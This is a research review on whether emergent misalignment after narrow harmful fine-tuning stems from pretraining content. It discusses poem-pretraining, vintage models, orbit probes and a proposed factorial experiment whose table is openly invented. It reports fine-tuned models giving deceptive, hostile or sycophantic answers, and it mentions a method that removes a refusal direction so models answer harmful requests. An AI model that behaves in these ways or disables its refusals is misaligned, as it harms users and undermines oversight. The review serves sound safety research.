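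Researchers took Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model that had already finished its ordinary training, and trained it further to predict the text of 42,700 poems. They then fine-tuned it on harmful medical advice, which had nothing to do with the poems. The model gave misaligned answers to 53.8 per cent of security questions and 60.4 per cent of legal questions, compared with 24.5 and 23.8 per cent for a model that had the same fine-tuning without the poems. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share was 45.0 per cent with the poems and 13.5 per cent without them.

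However, the comparison model had no continued pretraining. Any long period of training on raw text might weaken a finished model's instruction training and leave it more vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. Training the comparison model on the same amount of plain prose would have tested this.

Hu and colleagues ran a closer control on a smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They replaced the metaphors in the poems with mask tokens and fine-tuned the model on harmful legal advice. On security questions, the model gave misaligned answers 7.0 per cent of the time without training on poems, 12.9 per cent after training on masked poems and 16.4 per cent after training on complete poems. On medical questions, the figures were 24.4, 28.5 and 33.8 per cent. With the metaphors masked, 63 per cent of the increase remained on security questions and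 44 per cent on medical questions, so the result supports at most a partial role for metaphors.

They also masked metaphors in the harmful medical advice itself. After training on this version, Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers to 28.8 per cent of security questions, compared with 47.1 per cent when they masked the same number of random tokens instead. But random tokens include many articles and punctuation marks, while metaphors are mostly verbs and nouns that carry much of the meaning. Masking an equal number of literal verbs and nouns would be a fairer comparison.

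### Scale, timing and controls

The four studies with detailed results trade size against control, and none of them combines a large language model with repeated pretraining runs.

| Study | Models | When the data differed | Main comparison | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Small transformers | From the start | Different amounts of practice, or none, at one ability | Number not given in the main text |
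| *Alignment Pretraining* | 6.9 billion weights | Throughout, in mid-training or at the end | Text about AI removed or added | One per condition |
| *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* | GPT-2 small | From the start | Four shares of variant 2 | One reported per share |
| Hu and colleagues | 8 and 32 billion weights | After ordinary training | With and without poems; masked poems for the smaller model | One figure per condition |

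Only two of these studies changed pretraining from the start and then measured how far a narrow fine-tuning spread. The change had an effect for a hard task in the artificial world, but no consistent effect in the four language models pretrained on different text about AI. The results may differ because the artificial world's data changed much more. Variant 2's share of the answers there rose from about a third to all of them. In the language models' data, the synthetic documents about AI made up only 1 per cent, and the filter left most writing about human cruelty and deceit in place.

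Neither study included a model that had never been trained on the bad behaviour, since even the lowest share of variant 2 was 32.5 per cent. Jain and colleagues pretrained a model on stories without twists, but they tested only how quickly it could learn to write one. They did not test whether fine-tuning on another story feature would cause models pretrained on stories with twists to write them.

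## Models tested on subjects missing from their pretraining data

Filtering a subject out of web text is difficult because many documents mention it in passing. Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by training a model only on text written before the subject existed. If the model can still do tasks involving the subject, it may be applying what it learned from other subjects, using information in the prompt, or drawing on later text included in its training data by mistake. Only the first would show that representations carry over to a new subject.

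### A language model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a language model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They call models trained on old text "vintage". They also trained a twin on modern web text. The twin has the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of computation, according to the project's model page (talkie-lm, *talkie-1930-13b*).

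Digital computers did not exist in 1930, so the researchers used Python programming as an unfamiliar subject. They tested several pairs of vintage and modern models, trained with increasing amounts of computation, on HumanEval, a set of short problems that each give the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples, gave each model 100 attempts at every problem, and counted the problems it solved at least once.

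The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training data included code, but improved slowly with scale. All their correct solutions were either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or slight edits of an example in the prompt. Levine and colleagues highlight a case in which the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places forward, and the model had to write the decoding function. It copied the encoding function and changed one plus sign to a minus sign.

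Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. With 100 attempts, though, luck could also explain it. The function contains three plus or minus signs, and reversing the right one solves the problem. Suppose a model nearly always copies the function unchanged, but reverses one of the three signs at random in 5 per cent of its attempts. Each attempt then has a 1 in 60 chance of success, and the chance of at least one success is

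1 − (59/60)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.81

Reversing the right sign in most attempts would be much better evidence. The model could then have learned from old books on arithmetic and ciphers that shifting back undoes a shift, and taken only the notation from the prompt.

The comparison with the twin is also imperfect because the two models' training texts differ in quality as well as in subject. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy. Part of the remaining gap may come from poor scans. For a given amount of computation, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts achieved 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

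According to the model card for *talkie-1930-coder*, programmers have also fine-tuned the 1930 model on 100,000 records of AI agents working on software problems. The resulting model solved an average of 20 out of 446 problems (4.48 per cent) in a standard test of repairing real software. Programming was missing only from pretraining, since the fine-tuning data contained a great deal of code. One would have to give the same fine-tuning to a network with random weights to find out what the old text contributed, and to the web-trained twin to find out how much modern text adds.

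### How much later text leaked in

Text from after the training cutoff clearly reached the vintage models built by Levine and colleagues, although they describe such models as free of contamination by construction. When a user asked who was president of the United States in 1936, the model's answer was Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and it included some of his New Deal laws. (Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to the 13-billion-weight model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another.) The larger model also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

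The researchers had screened the documents with a classifier that looked for anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. Later text can enter through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. The newest transcription systems also sometimes insert modern facts that are not on the page.

If even 0.01 per cent of the 260 billion tokens were leaked text from after 1930, the leak would contain 26 million tokens, or 52,000 pages of 500 tokens each. A small fraction of those pages could be enough to teach a model some Python. Nobody has measured the actual share. The improvement with scale does not rule out leaked text as the cause, because larger models also tend to remember rare text better.

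Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, compared several vintage models' answers about events after their cutoff dates, including those of their own TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on text dated 1700 to 1913. They took events from Wikipedia's timelines, asked each model to explain them and give the year, and had a modern model mark the answers. Under the strict criterion, an answer needed the right year and some correct information not already in the question. The relaxed criterion did not require the right year.

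| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 1930 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, instruction-trained | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, instruction-trained | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, instruction-trained | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

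The highest figure for later events, 0.9 per cent, is about nine events out of 1,025. A model recalls only some of what it has read, so this figure doesn't directly measure how many later events appear in talkie's training data. If talkie recalled leaked events as easily as earlier ones, its data would cover about 0.9/53.3, or 1.7 per cent, of the later events. The true share could be higher, since leaked events probably appear rarely in the data and would be harder to recall. It could also be lower, because a good guess from the wording of the question may count as correct under the relaxed criterion.

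Instruction training tripled talkie's score on later events. It may simply have made the model better at answering questions, as it did for earlier events. It could also have added modern knowledge, because Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers and take part in its training conversations. Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern knowledge out of TypewriterLM by allowing only answers built from the words of a historical source passage, plus a short list of function words.

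They traced two of their own leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes from long-running series. The library's records can date such volumes to the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can appear to predate 1913. Questions about events would not detect leaked Python code. Luo and colleagues add that such questions would also miss leaked social values, which matters for any attempt to study a model's character this way.

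### Unfamiliar subject or unfamiliar style

Text from before 1931 differs from web text in both style and subject, and it is easy to confuse their effects on a test score. Luo and colleagues tried to separate them using HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They kept only scenes with fairly timeless subjects, such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern model rewrite some of them in the prose of the 1800s. On the rewritten scenes, the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 per cent, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent. Talkie's score hardly changed. The rewritten set was smaller than the original, but harder questions alone would not have raised TypewriterLM's score.

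*Chronologic* (2026) tests how well language models represent the past. When it scored models by the probability they assigned to each answer, talkie's base model did best in every category. Models trained mainly on recent text could do worse than random guessing on some questions, because they assigned a higher probability to a long answer in modern prose than to the authentic one. A model may therefore score poorly on an unfamiliar subject because the wording is unfamiliar, even when it has learned the relevant concepts.

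### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

Simulated data avoids both leakage and differences in style, and researchers know exactly which rule produced it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position of each planet in 10 million simulated solar systems. In new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. At 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

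The training data contained no forces, but the same law that produced the orbits also determines them. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, and r is the distance between them. If the model had learned this law in order to predict orbits, a few examples of forces should have been enough for it to predict the rest. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on the forces at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

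They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a model cannot infer that mass from the planet's positions. The researchers therefore added two known forces from each test orbit to the fine-tuning data, so that the model only had to predict how the force changed with distance. They used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data, to find the law implied by the model's predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), did not depend on distance. A simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct formula every time.

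Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. This may go too far, because all five samples were drawn at random from one fine-tuned model's predictions. If those predictions were merely inaccurate, the search would still fit an odd formula to each sample. The experiment shows that the model did not apply Newton's law, but the formulas need not describe anything it had learned instead.

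### The inductive-bias probe

Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive-bias probe to test for more than one physical quantity. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some rules over others when many fit the data equally well. The probe starts from a proposed state, the set of facts that should determine every outcome. For an orbit, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

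The researchers next create many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state. For the orbits, they create 100 datasets of 100 examples each. They fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained model on each dataset, then run every copy on the same new inputs. They look at which inputs receive similar predictions from copy after copy, rather than whether each prediction is right, because many functions of the state would fit so few examples. If the pretrained model relies on the state, the inputs that receive similar predictions should have similar states.

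Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to a much simpler world, a row of five positions. A counter starts at position 1 and at each step moves right, left or stays. The sequences right-left-right and right-stay-stay both end at position 2, while right-right-right ends at position 4. Each small dataset gives every position a random label, 0 or 1. If a model keeps track of the position, every copy gives the first two sequences the same label, and about half the copies give the first and third the same label. If a model relies on the last move, every copy gives the first and third the same label.

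One score measures whether inputs in the same state receive the same prediction, and a second measures whether inputs in different states receive different predictions. Both are needed because a model that always gave the same answer would score perfectly on the first and fail the second. For the orbits, where the state is continuous, the researchers compared the model's predictions with those of a method given the true state. The model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

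Results from the board game Othello suggest why this happens. The transformer's preferred next move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time, but it scored only 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. It was worse at telling two boards apart if they allowed the same next moves (0.46) than if they allowed different ones (0.63). Training a model to predict the next move does little to make it represent differences that do not affect the available moves. When a later task depends on those differences, the model makes mistakes that no one would expect from the rules of the game or the fine-tuning data.

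This is a clear case of pretraining causing odd behaviour outside its domain, although the cause is a shortcut that leaves information out, unlike the rich personas proposed for chat models. Pretraining can still teach a model something useful when its probe score is low. A transformer with random starting weights scored higher than the pretrained one for telling boards apart (0.84) and about the same for treating identical boards alike (0.71). But when the researchers trained both to judge which colour had more pieces on the board, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the other 75.4 per cent.

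### How design changes what a model learns from orbits

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit model failed because of its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. At the start of training, the network represents neighbouring bins no more similarly than distant ones, so it has to learn the layout of space from the data. The published model had learned this layout only roughly. A model cannot compute the right force on a planet without an accurate distance from the sun, so Liu and colleagues gave their own models the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the positions during training, which taught the models to recover from small errors.

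These changes alone did not produce Newton's law. That depended on how many past positions the model could see. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's position r, measured from the sun, changes approximately according to

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² GM r(t)/|r(t)|³

where M is the mass of the sun. The last term is the effect of gravity. A model that sees only the two latest positions has to calculate this term, whereas a model that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

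Liu and colleagues found both solutions by using a linear formula to predict physical quantities from the models' internal activity. In the model given two positions, the formula accounted for about 99.9 per cent of the variation in force, but only about 90 per cent of the variation in the shape of the ellipse. In the model given 100 positions, it accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in force and 99.8 per cent in shape. Changing the number of positions, with the same kind of data, therefore led to different representations.

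The reply has limits too. Its simulations always set GM to 1, so the model never had to work out the sun's mass. In the original experiment that mass varied, and working it out takes at least three positions rather than two, because the sun's pull first shows up as a change in the planet's velocity. Liu and colleagues tested only whether the model represented force. They did not repeat the fine-tuning on forces, which would have shown whether the model could use that representation for a new task. The models that saw more positions also made more accurate predictions, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would choose the design that fits ellipses.

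### New data from a familiar source

Time-series foundation models forecast quantities such as electricity demand or website traffic. Their developers usually test them on public data that may have been in the pretraining data. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) avoided this by testing six pretrained models, all published before 2026, on observations from 2026. They compared these models with four classical methods and three models trained separately on each dataset.

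The pretrained models did best on five of seven groups of data. On weekly visits to Wikipedia pages, the best pretrained model's error was 28 per cent lower than that of the best classical method. A classical method did best on electricity data, and no method clearly beat a naive forecast on exchange rates. Neither the regularity nor the noisiness of the data explained where the pretrained models did well.

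The pretraining data was a better explanation. Google's TimesFM models had been pretrained mostly on Wikipedia page visits up to late 2023. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models on every series and compared TimesFM with Amazon's Chronos models. On average, TimesFM ranked 0.53 places better than Chronos on Wikipedia data but only 0.09 places better on everything else. Both families forecast the same series, so the difficulty of the Wikipedia data cannot explain TimesFM's larger lead there.

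The effect is small. The reported rank correlation of 0.13 means TimesFM's advantage would be larger on a randomly chosen Wikipedia series than on a randomly chosen series from outside Wikipedia about 56.5 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The 1,500 Wikipedia series all come from one source, so the comparison tests only one familiar domain. TimesFM's architecture might also suit bursts of public attention. For these reasons, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi present the result as an association.

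Even so, their distinction between new data and a new domain applies equally to language models. An exam question written after a model's release cannot have been in its pretraining data, but thousands of similar questions may have been. Testing on recent material rules out memorised answers but does not show whether the model can handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

### Between language and other kinds of data

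A stronger claim is that pretraining on language helps with data that has nothing to do with language. In 2021, Lu and colleagues reported that transformers pretrained on text could learn unrelated tasks even with most of their weights frozen. This suggested that pretraining had taught them some general way of processing sequences. A later reply found that tuning choices explained much of the result. Tuning matters because a comparison model trained from scratch can look worse than it is if its settings are poor. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi mention a similar dispute about forecasting, where Tan and colleagues questioned in 2024 whether language models contribute anything.

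Results can also fail to carry over in the other direction, from orbits or board games to language models. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked for the missing values without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor.

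These models' pretraining data certainly included Newton's law, so they must have failed for a different reason from the orbit model. They had the relevant knowledge but either did not recognise that it applied or could not carry out the calculation. Telling them that the numbers were forces would have helped separate these explanations.

Language models may also be less prone to the shortcut found in models trained on Othello. Two different Othello boards can allow the same moves, but almost any difference between two situations could affect what somebody writes about them. Training on varied text therefore encourages a model to represent many more distinctions. It still does little to encourage representing a difference that people rarely write about, and fine-tuning on a task that depends on such a difference could produce similar mistakes.

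## What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would combine three methods that researchers have mostly used separately: controlled pretraining data, repeated training runs, and interventions on a representation inside the model. *Alignment Pretraining* and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* are partial versions of this test, but neither reported repeated pretraining runs or traced the difference in behaviour to a representation.

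### Decisions to make before training

Suppose researchers suspect that misalignment after training on bad medical advice depends on pretraining text, in novels or on forums, in which characters give malicious advice or enjoy hurting people. Before training anything, they would write down this content, the representation they think it creates, the test prompts, the scoring rule and the smallest effect that would matter. Choosing these after seeing the results would make it easy to find an effect by chance. If they tried 20 independent combinations of content, representation and test, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

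Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that researchers across AI describe finished models in great detail but rarely predict, before training, what a model will do. One exception is the use of scaling laws to forecast a model's pretraining error from its size and computing budget.

The representation needs a definition that works in every model. The same direction can stand for different things in two networks, so researchers could use the same procedure to find a direction in each model, rather than use the same direction in all of them. For example, they could subtract a model's average activations on ordinary speech from its average activations on malicious speech, using passages matched in subject and length. They could then use held-out passages to test how well the resulting direction separates the two kinds of speech.

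Comparing sparse autoencoder features would be less reliable. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders with different random initialisations can learn different features, so a feature could be missing from one model's autoencoder by chance. Any procedure also needs to be tried on models outside the main test, because *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature.

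### Four versions of the pretraining data

The test would mainly compare a model trained on the full data with one trained on data filtered to remove the suspected content. But filtering out malicious characters also removes a lot of fiction and dialogue. A control model would therefore train on data that keeps the suspected content but loses an equal amount of unrelated text of the same kinds, such as adventure stories and travel forums. The same spare documents would replace the removed text in both the filtered and control data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, repeated documents replaced the removed text, so the filtered model differed from the baseline in repetition as well as in content.

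Any filter will miss some of the content. If the content makes up 1 per cent of 100 billion tokens, a filter that catches 95 per cent of it leaves 50 million tokens, which could be enough to matter, as with the leaks into vintage models. The researchers would need to check a sample of the filtered data by hand and measure whether the representation is weaker in the filtered models.

The late-data condition tests whether the representation has to form early. Its models train on filtered data for the first 90 per cent of pretraining and receive all the suspected content in the last 10 per cent. If exposure is enough, they should behave like models trained on the full data. However, this condition changes density as well as timing, because the content makes up about 10 per cent of the training data in that last stretch instead of 1 per cent. Biderman and colleagues also note that data from later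 in training has more influence on behaviour. Putting the same dense block near the start of another set of runs would help to separate timing from density.

Every model then receives the same instruction training and the same fine-tuning on bad medical advice. A second copy of each model trains on good answers to the same questions. The instruction data should contain no requests to play evil characters, since these could create the representation in the filtered models and hide the effect of the filtering.

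### Calculating the effect of the content

All the results in this table are invented.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned answers before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on bad advice | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4% | 30% | 26 points |
| Filtered | 3% | 12% | 9 points |
| Control | 4% | 29% | 25 points |
| Late | 4% | 18% | 14 points |

This is a factorial design, which means that it crosses two factors, here the pretraining data and the fine-tuning. The question is whether the effect of fine-tuning depends on the pretraining data, and the interaction measures this:

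(30 − 4) − (12 − 3) = 26 − 9 = 17 points

The 18-point gap between 30 and 12 includes a 1-point difference that existed before the fine-tuning, which leaves 17 points. The control models rise by 25 points, so removing unrelated text makes hardly any difference. The late models rise by 5 points more than the filtered ones. Late exposure therefore recovers 5 of the 17 points, and the other 12 depend on earlier or less concentrated exposure.

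The interaction also cancels out any effect of fine-tuning that is the same in both groups. If training on good medical answers raised the rates by 5 points each, to 9 and 8 per cent, the bad answers themselves would account for 21 and 4 points, and the difference would still be 17. If good answers affected the two groups unequally, the researchers would have to subtract the effect in each group separately.

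Whether an interaction appears can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the rate of misaligned answers rose from 10 to 25 per cent with the content and from 2 to 6 per cent without it. The interaction is 11 percentage points, but the odds of a misaligned answer roughly triple in both groups, so there is almost no interaction on the odds scale. In the table, the odds rise about tenfold with the content and about 4.4-fold without it, so the conclusion holds on both scales. The researchers should choose the main scale in advance and also report the other.

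### Removing and transplanting the representation

The next step is to remove the direction from the fine-tuned models. If this lowers the rate in the full-data models from 30 to 15 per cent, the direction accounts for 15 of the 26 points. Removing random directions of the same size shows how much of the fall comes from simply disturbing the model. Vetter and colleagues used random features for the same purpose when they tested steering.

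The removal must also leave the model's other abilities intact. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite Arditi and colleagues (2024) as a good example. In several open models, Arditi and colleagues removed a direction thought to control refusals. The models stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

The 15 points that depend on the direction may not all be among the 17 that depend on the content. If the contributions add up, the overlap could be as small as 15 + 17 − 26 = 6 points. To measure it, the researchers would also remove the corresponding direction from the filtered models. Suppose this lowers their rate from 12 to 10 per cent, and that removal doesn't change either group's rate before fine-tuning. Removal then lowers the full-data models' rate by 15 points and the filtered models' rate by 2, so the direction accounts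 for 13 of the 17 points. This figure is the closest to a test of the whole hypothesis because it connects the content, the representation and the behaviour.

Removing a direction can make its effect look too small if another part of the network takes over, or too large if the direction also carries something else, such as a blunt tone.

A transplant instead gives a filtered model the representation it lacks. Because the two networks arrange their activity differently, the researchers would first run both on the same ordinary texts and fit a linear map from the full-data model's activations to the filtered model's. They would use this map to translate the direction, then add the translated direction to the filtered model whenever the original is active in the full-data model, at the same strength.

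Adding a malicious direction to almost any model might make it malicious, so the test needs to check when misalignment increases. Before fine-tuning, the full-data models have the representation but give misaligned answers only 4 per cent of the time. A filtered model with the transplant should also stay near 4 per cent before fine-tuning, then rise well above 12 per cent after the same fine-tuning.

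A failed transplant would be weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the filtered model may lack the later components that respond to the direction. Similarly, the Llama base model did not backtrack when researchers added the backtracking direction. Feng and colleagues' method of moving components by adding and subtracting weights might work better between filtered and late models, which share the first 90 per cent of their training.

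### Results that would refute the hypothesis

Each claim within the hypothesis has its own measurement and its own way of failing.

| Claim | Measurement | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | How well the direction separates malicious from ordinary speech in full-data base models | No better than in a network with random weights |
| Use | Fall after removal (15 of 26 points) | No larger than after removing random directions |
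| Origin | Interaction (17 points) | No meaningful interaction, although filtering weakened the representation |
| All three together | Part of the interaction that removal eliminates (13 of 17 points) | Close to zero |

The condition in the row for origin is needed because, if the filtered models become just as misaligned as the others, a defender of the hypothesis can say that different text supplied the same representation. Measuring the representation in the filtered models shows whether this happened. If it is still at full strength, the experiment refutes only the claim about this particular content. If it has nearly disappeared and misalignment still rises as much as in the other models, the hypothesis is wrong about this behaviour, at least for the representation the researchers named.

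Results from the control models could also refute the claim about origin. If removing travel forums reduced misalignment as much as removing malicious characters, the reduction would come from some effect that any such filtering has on a model.

To refute the hypothesis, the whole confidence interval for the interaction has to lie below the smallest effect that would matter, say 5 points. A statistically insignificant interaction would not be enough. For instance, an estimate of 2 points with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −14 to 18 is compatible both with no effect and with the 17 points in the example.

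Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to specify what evidence would falsify a proposed mechanism, and to name at least one competing explanation they tried to distinguish from it. They also separate three kinds of claim. A behavioural claim is about how often a model does something under a given test. A functional claim is that the behaviour has some effect relevant to safety, such as misleading people. A causal-mechanistic claim is about why the behaviour happens, and supporting it requires interventions and tests of alternative explanations. The pretraining-origin hypothesis is causal-mechanistic, so a high rate of misaligned answers is not enough to support it.

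### The number of runs

A standard formula gives the approximate number of runs needed for each version of the data:

n ≈ 15.7σ²/δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect. Each pretraining run contributes one rise in misalignment, and σ is the standard deviation of those rises between runs on the same data. The constant is 2(1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent false-positive rate and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference.

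Detecting a 10-point interaction takes about 3 runs per version if σ is 4 points, and about 10 if σ is 8. The formula treats σ as known. If the researchers have to estimate σ from the same few runs, they need about 4 and 12 runs per version instead.

Repeating the fine-tuning can save pretraining runs. If pretraining contributes a standard deviation of σₚ, fine-tuning contributes σ_f, and the researchers fine-tune each pretrained model m times with different seeds, the variance of a model's average rise is

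σ² = σₚ² + σ_f²/m

If the standard deviation were 4 points between pretraining runs and 7 points between fine-tunings (both invented values), one fine-tuning per model would give a σ of about 8.1, and the test would need about 10 pretraining runs. Five fine-tunings per model would lower σ to about 5.1 and the number of pretraining runs to about 4. Sampling more answers from a single fine-tuned model does not reduce either source of variation.

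Refuting the hypothesis takes more runs than confirming a large effect. Detecting or ruling out a 5-point interaction takes about 10 runs per version if the standard deviation across runs is 4 points, and about 40 if it is 8.

The average may also be a poor summary. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that, near the point where an ability first appears, runs can fall into separate clusters that generalise differently. If half the runs ended near 5 per cent and half near 35, the average would be 20 per cent, although no run ended near it. By the formula, a 10-point effect would then need about 35 runs, because σ would be 15. Comparing the share of runs in each cluster would be more informative than comparing averages.

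### The cost of computing

Pretraining takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, because each weight needs about two operations per token to make a prediction and four more to calculate the update. (The parameters are the model's weights.) A model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens therefore needs

6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations

By the same formula, each model in *Alignment Pretraining*, with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs, or 38 times as many as a small run. Each took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so a small run at the same efficiency would take about 530. Twelve runs each on full, filtered and control data make a total of 36. The 12 late models can start from saved copies of the filtered ones, so together they add the equivalent of only 1.2 runs. Pretraining for the whole experiment would therefore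 take about as many GPU-hours as one run of *Alignment Pretraining*.

Such small models may not show the behaviour. Vetter and colleagues mention earlier work that produced emergent misalignment in models with fewer than a billion parameters, but developers usually train small open models on far more than 100 billion tokens. A sensible first step is to pretrain one model on the full data and fine-tune it on bad advice. If it doesn't become misaligned, or can't write coherent answers, there is no effect to explain with the other runs. Making both the model and the dataset ten times larger would take 100 times as much compute.

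### Cheaper substitutes

Open checkpoints, the publicly released versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining, let researchers run a test without pretraining a new model. Giving each checkpoint the same narrow fine-tuning would show when in pretraining the model becomes susceptible to unexpected out-of-domain behaviour, but not which content was responsible, because later checkpoints differ from earlier ones in more than the content they were trained on.

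Some developers release suites of models that share data and architecture but differ in random seed, which could provide an estimate of σ before anyone pays for new pretraining. Existing evidence doesn't settle how large σ would be. *Alignment Pretraining* cites work suggesting that language-model training is surprisingly stable across seeds, while Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that even high-level findings can change with the seed. Fine-tuning every model in such a suite on bad medical advice would measure the variation that matters here. A suite cannot test origin, though, because every run uses the same content.

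Continued pretraining of an existing base model can add suspected content but can't undo the model's earlier training. It resembles the late models, except that the earlier data was not filtered. A null result would mean little, since ordinary web text may already have supplied the representation. A positive result would show that more of the content increases the effect, and could help researchers decide which content is worth a full experiment.

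The models released with *Alignment Pretraining* are closer to what the test requires, because their pretraining differs in known ways. Researchers could find and remove representations in these models using little more compute than fine-tuning takes, but the test would still lack repeated pretraining runs.

Data attribution, for example with influence functions, could narrow the search for suspected content. Biderman and colleagues warn that attribution methods differ in what they estimate. Some estimate which documents would matter if one reshuffled the data and trained again, while others estimate how much each document affected one particular run. Twins trained on several random orders of the data show which documents matter across retraining. A document that happened to come last in a single run might affect that model strongly and the others very little.

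### Measuring misalignment

Poor measurement could make even a well-designed experiment misleading. Many studies of emergent misalignment use either about 50 prompts or fewer than ten, and have a language model judge the answers. Gupta and colleagues tested how much the scoring rules affect the result by applying different rules to the same answers. For a model trained on harmful legal advice, the misalignment rate was 26.87 per cent when only scores below 30 counted as misaligned, and 42.00 per cent when a score of exactly 30 also counted. When they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, the rate was 32.71 per cent under both rules.

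The choice of judge also affects the measured rate. For a model trained on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, the rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent across judges and boundary rules. Using the same judge and rule for all the twins removes much, but not all, of this problem. If counting scores of exactly 30 raised every rate by the same ratio, 42.00 to 26.87, the hypothetical interaction would grow from 17 to about 27 points. Its sign would not change, but its size would mean little outside the experiment.

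Gupta and colleagues tried two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, and both produced some misaligned answers. With weighted scoring, the rate was 5.88 per cent after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.52 per cent after training on 200 ordinary answers with a scatological theme. These baselines matter because a study that Gupta and colleagues cite reported a lower rate, 4.01 per cent, after training on misaligned code. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, by contrast, training on good answers to the same prompts as the harmful data caused almost no misalignment. Good answers alone may therefore be too weak a control, so the twins should also be trained on a harmless dataset that is as unusual as the harmful one.

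Excluding incoherent answers can distort the comparison between twins. Gupta and colleagues' aesthetic model gave 1,200 answers, of which 918 counted as coherent and 54 as misaligned. The misalignment rate is therefore 5.9 per cent of coherent answers but 4.5 per cent of all answers. If filtering made a twin less coherent, its rate would be based on a smaller and perhaps unusual set of answers, so the researchers should report both rates.

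Human checks help only if the test is sound. Gupta and colleagues audited DeceptionBench, whose developers reported 97.1 per cent agreement with human raters. In 27 of its 150 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt omitted the fact the model was supposed to be lying about.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* replaces the single rate with eight: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. It has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each behaviour, and two judges from different developers. For each behaviour, it calculates

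Δ = (r' − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r' the rate after. The result is the share of the possible increase that actually happened. This matters most for deception, which already had base rates between 46 and 70 per cent. A model that rose from 60 to 77 per cent would score 0.425, the same as one that rose from 0 to 42.5.

The benchmark's developers applied it to eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and compared the results with those from the usual eight questions. The eight-question rate correlated strongly with the overall amount of change (rank correlation 0.84) but was a poor guide to the kind of change. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave a rate of zero on the eight questions, averaged over the models, but shifted discrimination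 by 0.18.

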